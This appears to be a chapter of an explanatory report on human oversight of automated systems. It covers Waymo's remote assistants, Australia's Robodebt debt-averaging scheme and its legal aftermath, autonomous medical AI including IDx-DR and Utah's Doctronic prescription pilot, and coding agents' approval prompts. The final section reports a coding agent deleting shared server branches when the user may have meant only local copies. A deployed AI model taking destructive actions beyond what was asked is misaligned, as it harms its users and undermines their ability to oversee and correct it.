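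About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objected that they may not know American road rules and that messages take longer to reach them. The delay seems the weaker objection, because the difference is small compared with the seconds a person takes to read the scene and respond. Waymo reported typical one-way delays of 250 milliseconds to its overseas centres and 150 milliseconds to its American ones. The cars also brake and swerve in emergencies without help. Waymo replied that it teaches overseas staff the local American road rules, and it keeps collisions and other complex emergencies for a specialist team in the United States.

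When Markey's office published its report, no federal standards covered remote assistants' qualifications, workload or response times. California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that include licensing and training requirements for remote assistants, according to The Robot Report. On 30 July, the US road safety regulator announced plans to update its guidance on automated vehicles, including remote assistance (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

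Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The notice goes to the manufacturer even if the car was following a remote assistant's advice.

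## Robodebt: welfare debts raised without an officer's check

Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had under-reported their wages while on welfare benefits, and to demand money back from them. The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, is one of the best-known failures of automated systems, and it was run by a government rather than by a company that a regulator could fine or strip of its licence. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and went through four versions, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*.

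A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The report's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department had worked before and what it changed.

### From a reason to investigate to a debt

Employers tell the Australian Taxation Office how much they paid each worker in a financial year, while people on benefits report their earnings every fortnight. For years, the department had compared the two sets of records and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Officers took on about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer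 required the employer to give more exact payment details. The department could raise a debt, which means recording that the person owed money and starting to recover it, only after these checks. The data match was a recommendation, since an officer had to act on it before anything happened.

Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as sufficient evidence for a debt. It sent recipients the figure and told them to go online to confirm or correct it. If someone didn't respond or couldn't explain the discrepancy, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and raised a debt for any overpayment this implied. It did the same to people who confirmed the yearly total, and nobody had warned them that it would.

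Suppose Anna earns $26,000 working from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year (all sums are in Australian dollars). From January to June she has no work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 that fortnight.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
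|---|---|---|
| What Anna earned per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging gives per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Overpayment that averaging implies | None | $450 |

The software divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight. With that income, Anna's benefit would have fallen by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850. The department usually added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to $6,435. Anna was entitled to all of the $6,500 in benefits she had received, so she owes nothing.

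Averaging gets Anna's yearly income right but puts half of it in the wrong months. The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it. Averaging works for someone who earns a steady wage all year. It would also have worked for Anna if her employer had reported that she worked only until December, but employers didn't have to report dates more precise than the financial year.

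### Who did the checking

One payslip could clear up Anna's case. An officer would once have asked her employer for the details, but now she had to find them herself, sometimes for work she had done five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to make people reply online.

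On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this was close to level 6, where a system acts unless a person vetoes it. But the veto belonged to the person who would have to pay the debt, and she might not know she had it. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that were often years old. Its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

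The department expected to save money mainly by no longer having officers review cases. That work passed to recipients, who were often badly placed to do it. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The first stage of Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and, the commission thought, had probably found most of the overpaid money. A discrepancy in the remaining files was therefore weaker evidence of a debt, yet the department now required less proof before raising one.

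### The warnings

Lawyers questioned averaging before the scheme began and repeatedly while it was running. Some of their advice went to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, and the rest went to the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | They tell ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change, but the Cabinet proposal in March omits averaging and states that no new law is needed |
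| January 2017 | The press reports false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates | Social Services gets new in-house advice that averaging is acceptable "as a last resort" |
| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal cancel debts because averaging can't prove them | Human Services corrects those cases and carries on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice states that the law does not permit averaging | Nobody has the draft finalised or acts on it |
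| March 2019 | Government solicitors find no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | Human Services recalculates that person's debt as zero and asks the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone can't establish a debt | The government settles another case, *Amato*, and stops relying on averaging alone in November |

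The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, could have ended the scheme two years earlier. But in April 2017 he reported that its rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then quoted him to their critics. Social Services had explained the 2014 advice to him by falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the proposal to let recipients correct the figures, which they had always been able to do.

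The tribunal had found the fault in individual cases. Learning, the fifth of Sheridan's tasks for a supervisor, would have meant changing the rule for everyone, but Human Services treated each decision as applying to one person. It did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a ruling from the tribunal's higher level. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Some staff had doubts too. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, names an assistant director, Tenille Collins, who had expressed reservations about the lack of testing in 2014.

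### What it cost, and who answered for it

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count, "more than 500,000 victims". The refunds and write-offs do not measure all of the harm. Families received demands at Christmas, and by early 2017 the press had reported a young man's suicide.

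Recipients brought a class action in November 2019. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement, under which the government agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the recipients' lawyers appealed against the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a new one, under which the government will pay another $475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The whole new agreement is worth $548.5 million (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). The new claims included misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Because the parties settled, no trial decided whether any official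 had acted with that knowledge or indifference.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It began an investigation in April 2025, after Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals (Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

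The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to investigators would not be admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four: Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Kathryn Campbell and Scott Morrison, who as minister had authorised the proposal's development and later became prime minister.

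Both corruption findings concern lies to other officials, not the decision to demand money without proof. The investigation covered only particular events, so it does not rule out blame for other events. A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission had found in September 2024 that 12 current and former public servants, including Campbell, had breached the code of conduct over the scheme. Some of those still serving were sanctioned, but taxpayers pay the compensation.

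### Was automation to blame?

Robodebt used no artificial intelligence, and its central calculation was a division. One could therefore argue that the fault lay in an unlawful policy rather than in the computer that ran it. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University, took a similar view in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, saying that "it is not the machine that failed" but people's judgement of what it could do. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of specification, since the software followed the rule it was given.

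The best evidence for this view is that the department ran a manual version in 2015. Staff handled the cases, but they still relied on the employer's figure when a recipient did not reply. An officer following instructions could have sent Anna the same demand. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, also calls averaging a longstanding practice. Officers had used it before Robodebt, but according to the Royal Commission they did so in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

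However, the illegal rule is hard to separate from the automation. The law required the department to establish what people had earned in each fortnight, which takes an officer's time. The department could afford this for 20,000 files a year, but not for 20,000 a week at the cost it had promised. Averaging let it raise debts without the missing facts, and so without the officers who used to collect them. If the department had automated only the matching and kept its inquiries to employers, it would have raised fewer debts, but they would have had a proper basis.

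Automation also made the mistake much larger before anyone had to confront it. Every debt based on averaged income relied on the same faulty inference. Checking a few hundred debts against payslips would probably have revealed the problem, but the department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version.

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The manual version suggests that a human in the loop is not enough. An officer protects people like Anna only if the rules require her to look for evidence and let her drop the case when she finds none.

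### A decision nobody made

No officer decided that people like Anna owed money, yet a debt is supposed to follow from somebody's decision. Australian social security law deals with this through a legal fiction called a deemed decision. The Secretary, who heads the department, may arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and the law treats them as the Secretary's own. This gives the recipient a decision to appeal against and an official who must defend it. Although the Secretary has the formal authority, whoever wrote the program's rules has the real authority over each case.

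Deeming a program's decision to be the Secretary's establishes who made it, but the decision still needs grounds. In *Amato*, the Federal Court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That is true whether the decision-maker is the Secretary or a program acting in the Secretary's name.

The status of a computer's output is less clear where no law deems it to be a decision. The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money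 and paid the lump sum in full. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office, although they agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one. They reasoned that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had sent the letter but had not yet considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office. The judges acknowledged that this might seem unfair, but thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often".

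Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that several departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and wrote that the usual description of a decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown a letter it had sent by pointing to what its officer had been thinking.

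The majority in *Pintarich* did not claim that their test fits every context, and the case involved an officer using a template, not a fully automated system. But if courts applied the test to a program with no human involvement, a person might be unable to hold the agency to a favourable letter, and might have no "decision" to challenge in court after an unfavourable one. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, therefore argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

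### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under that framework, people affected by automated decisions would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. It did not propose banning fully automated decisions, which European Union law restricts in some circumstances.

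Publishing the rules would have helped most with Robodebt. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sums, but anyone who saw the rule would have known it gave wrong answers for seasonal workers.

Most of the training the commission recommended was for people who did not work directly with the software. In-house lawyers would learn about their duty to give independent advice, and senior managers would spend time in front-line jobs. The commission also wanted managers to consult front-line staff properly when designing new programs.

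The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but on automation it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). It has moved faster on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, where the National Anti-Corruption Commission says it has implemented the recommendations. Those recommendations address the deception that got Robodebt through Cabinet and past the Ombudsman, but they do not require anyone to check an automated calculation.

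The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation on the framework in January 2025 but has not announced when it will publish a draft. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). That September she introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a decision was automated, explain its basis and guarantee a right to review. The House of Representatives is still considering the bill.

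The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, has warned that the government risks repeating Robodebt. The Centre's example is a tool that determines how much home care older people receive, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report. The tool often underestimates what people need, and the rules do not allow the human assessor to correct the result.

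## Medical AI, from flagging findings to deciding alone

Most medical AI leaves the decision to a doctor, unlike Australia's home-care tool, whose result the assessor cannot correct. Imaging software, for example, marks a suspicious spot on a scan, and the doctor accepts or dismisses it. But since 2018, an American system has diagnosed a form of eye disease with no doctor reading the images. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial of software that would eventually renew prescriptions by itself.

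### Looking for polyps with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the video, and the doctor decides what to do about them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later.

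Randomised trials have found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have worked with AI perform without it. Four Polish clinics had installed detection software at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

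With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. This was higher than the 22.4% on days without AI, but lower than their rate before the software arrived. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Still, if working with AI lowers doctors' performance on days without it, randomised trials that compare days with and without AI will overstate its benefit.

Something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates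 had been high partly by luck. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every factor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, added seasonal variation to the possible causes and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A clinic might correct lapses in motivation and focus more easily than a loss of skill.

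A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

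| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after working with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, did not differ significantly from those at the start. However, some of these doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian trial was larger and planned in advance, so the Polish result is better read as a warning than as an established effect.

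Neither study covers doctors who learn with AI from the beginning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

A doctor who makes the final decision can expect to be blamed if it is wrong. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how AI changes that blame. The university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether he was liable. The researchers randomly varied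 whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong.

In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did. When the AI had found a bleed that the radiologist missed, nearly three-quarters did. A radiologist therefore gains little protection from software whose reading matches his, but takes a considerable legal risk if he wrongly dismisses one of its findings.

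This gives doctors a reason to follow AI against their own judgement, besides the automation bias found in laboratory experiments. A radiologist who thinks a flagged spot is harmless may order another scan anyway, and the patient bears the cost and worry. If many radiologists do this, hospitals will keep paying for their judgement while the software decides who gets further tests.

Learning the software's error rate made jurors more lenient. In one version of the case, both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. Half of the jurors who were not told the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it clears that do contain a problem) sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told.

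A radiologist's workflow also affects how people judge his mistakes. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he had reviewed the scan once, but only 53% thought so if he had reviewed it twice. His mistake was the same in both cases. However, a second review takes time, and saving radiologists' time is one reason to buy AI.

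These participants read a short summary and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages are poor predictions of verdicts. The comparisons between versions are more reliable, because only the details about the AI or the radiologist's method changed.

### A diagnosis with no doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Patients should have their eyes checked regularly, but many never see an eye specialist. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is software that lets an ordinary clinic do the check. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software gives one of two results, either a referral to a specialist or an instruction to retest in 12 months. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first device to give a screening decision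 without a clinician interpreting the image.

The company tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist reading centre assessed each patient's eyes from better images. The researchers then compared the centre's conclusions with the software's for the 819 patients who had usable results from both.

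| | Software refers the patient | Software clears the patient |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| No or mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 |

The software detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90% of the others. The 65 people it referred unnecessarily will make a wasted visit to a specialist, who will find the error. But nobody checks the 581 people it cleared, and 25 of them, about 4%, had disease that needed a specialist's attention. They might not find out until their next test a year later, or until their sight gets worse.

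A family doctor who orders this test usually cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to check the result, so it would make little sense to hold her responsible for a wrong diagnosis. IDx, which developed the system, therefore accepted liability for its diagnoses when clinics use it as authorised, and took out malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, adopted a similar position in 2019. It holds that developers of autonomous medical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance.

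The maker's promise does not cover everything that can go wrong. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software does not look for other eye diseases such as glaucoma. A clinic that uses it on a patient outside this group, or loses a referral, may still be liable.

### Utah's prescription renewals

IDx-DR diagnoses but does not treat. Utah is piloting software, built by the health technology company Doctronic, to renew prescriptions by authorising a pharmacy to supply a drug. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

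A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs. It asks her whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects or new illnesses. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. If the records show a different dose or the case is complicated, the software passes it to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer a renewal to one.

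The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The state's contract with the company reduces doctors' involvement in three phases (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

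| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | Doctor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Over the loop |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Over the loop |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts the first-phase threshold at 250 prescriptions per drug class, which would keep doctors involved for longer.

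Reviewing this many renewals is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, and a reviewing doctor would recognise every one. The chance that the first 250 renewals include such a mistake is only 22%, rising to 71% after another 1,000. If the company then handles 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample has about a 5% chance of including one each month. After the first phase, a doctor would also find the mistake only once the prescription had gone to the pharmacy.

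#### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them did not need a doctor.

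Out of 1,000 requests, the software would therefore have sent about 65 renewals that a doctor would have held back. These renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the company rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

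The 91% may also overstate how often the software was right, because the doctors judged each renewal on information that the software had gathered. If the software never asked about a new symptom, the doctors could not know about it. The contract requires the reviewers to have a Utah licence but not to be independent of Doctronic. The company's earlier evidence came from its own study, in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care visits, not renewals.

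*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes the software as renewing prescriptions without a doctor, but in the state's published results, a doctor reviewed every renewal the software recommended. The results therefore show how it performs when it recommends renewals, but not when it acts alone. The 12-month contract, signed in October 2025, expires in late October 2026 unless the state extends it, for up to another year.

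#### The objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. In July, the board still wanted the pilot stopped.

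John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, has also warned that AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the doctor has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's software asks about side effects, but a patient who does not connect her rash with the drug may not mention it to a chatbot.

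The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responds in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that doctors covering for colleagues often approve queues of renewal requests with limited review of each patient. Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Patients who run out of a drug may also be harmed, and the memorandum includes an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but let them refuse both.

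This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the software with an ideal doctor. But the memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It defends the drug list by saying that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes to require laboratory results for two blood thinners, a drug that prevents clots and a blood pressure drug, all on the list, and to remove the heart drug flecainide. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these kinds of drugs. Their criticism suggests that the original review was not strict enough.

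The FDA reviewed a trial before it authorised IDx-DR, but it has not reviewed one for Doctronic. Utah waived its own rules for the Doctronic pilot. A state cannot waive federal law, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### Who is liable, and what doctors must still be able to do

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The contract with Utah preserves patients' right to sue and requires the company to cover any claims against the state agencies involved, but it sets no minimum amount of insurance. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so the limit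 would be $200 unless a patient had more than 50 renewals in six months.

In May 2026, the state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for claims over renewals, reasoning that the company exercises the kind of judgement for which doctors can be sued. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, has also criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability to injured patients. Insurance protects a patient only if she can establish that the company owes her something, so these terms matter as much as the insurance policy.

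Each renewal also carries a doctor's name. The state has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. That makes them less likely to be blamed for decisions they did not make, but it does not prevent a patient from suing them.

| System | Who decides | Who is likely to answer for a mistake |
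|---|---|---|
| AI that marks polyps or abnormal scans | The doctor | Mainly the doctor |
| IDx-DR | The software | The maker for the diagnosis, the clinic for misuse or a lost referral |
| Doctronic, phase 1 | A doctor, on the software's recommendation | The company and possibly the doctor |
| Doctronic, phases 2 and 3 | The software, unless it passes the case to a doctor | Mainly the company, if its terms allow the claim |

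Doctors need different skills, not simply fewer, as software takes over more of their work. A doctor doing a colonoscopy must still be able to find an adenoma that the software has not marked, and a radiologist must be able to form an opinion that differs from the AI's. A family doctor who uses IDx-DR does not need to read retinal photographs, but must recognise that a patient with sudden vision problems should see a specialist even if the software has cleared that patient.

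Like Bainbridge's plant operators, doctors who take over from Doctronic's software will mostly see difficult cases and get less practice on ordinary ones. In the third phase, the pharmacist may be the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the drug. The contract ensures that she knows the renewal came from an AI and has a doctor to contact, but it does not require Doctronic to show her the patient's answers.

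## Software agents and the approval prompt

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Developers who use coding agents, software agents that write and change computer programs, have often worked the same way, approving the agent's actions one at a time. Much of the evidence about supervising software agents comes from these developers, because they adopted agents early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the public service that lets other companies build on its Claude models. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

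### How a command gets permission

A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program on the developer's computer. Suppose a developer tells the agent that customers cannot log in and asks it to fix the problem. The model cannot open her files itself, so it sends the program a request to read one. The program returns the contents, and the model sends further requests, such as to change a line and then run the tests, until it reports that it has finished. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

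Before each action, the agent checks its permission rules, which can allow the action, forbid it, or require the agent to stop and ask the developer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's original default let the agent read files without asking but required approval to change a file or run a command. Once the developer approves a command, it usually runs with her access rights, so if she can delete the company's customer records, the agent can too. She can confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, but then she has to configure access to each new thing it needs.

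An example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log shows what the approval prompt is for. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Someone who read the command closely could have stopped it if they knew enough to see that it would affect the server.

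Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without asking. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

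A user can also create a rule in passing by clicking "don't ask again". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may have been tired of being asked.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic found in February 2026 that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code experience let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between one instruction and the next.

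The company interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users who approve each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the figures more cautiously, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

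People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) got similar answers from a survey of 203 developers. About 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who stops an agent for misreading a bug is supervising its work, but she might still not notice it deleting the wrong files.

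The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may disappear when measured per action. In Anthropic's data on expertise, a novice's instruction led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. At those rates, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. The comparison is rough because Anthropic judged expertise by how well a person understood the task, not by how long they had used the product.

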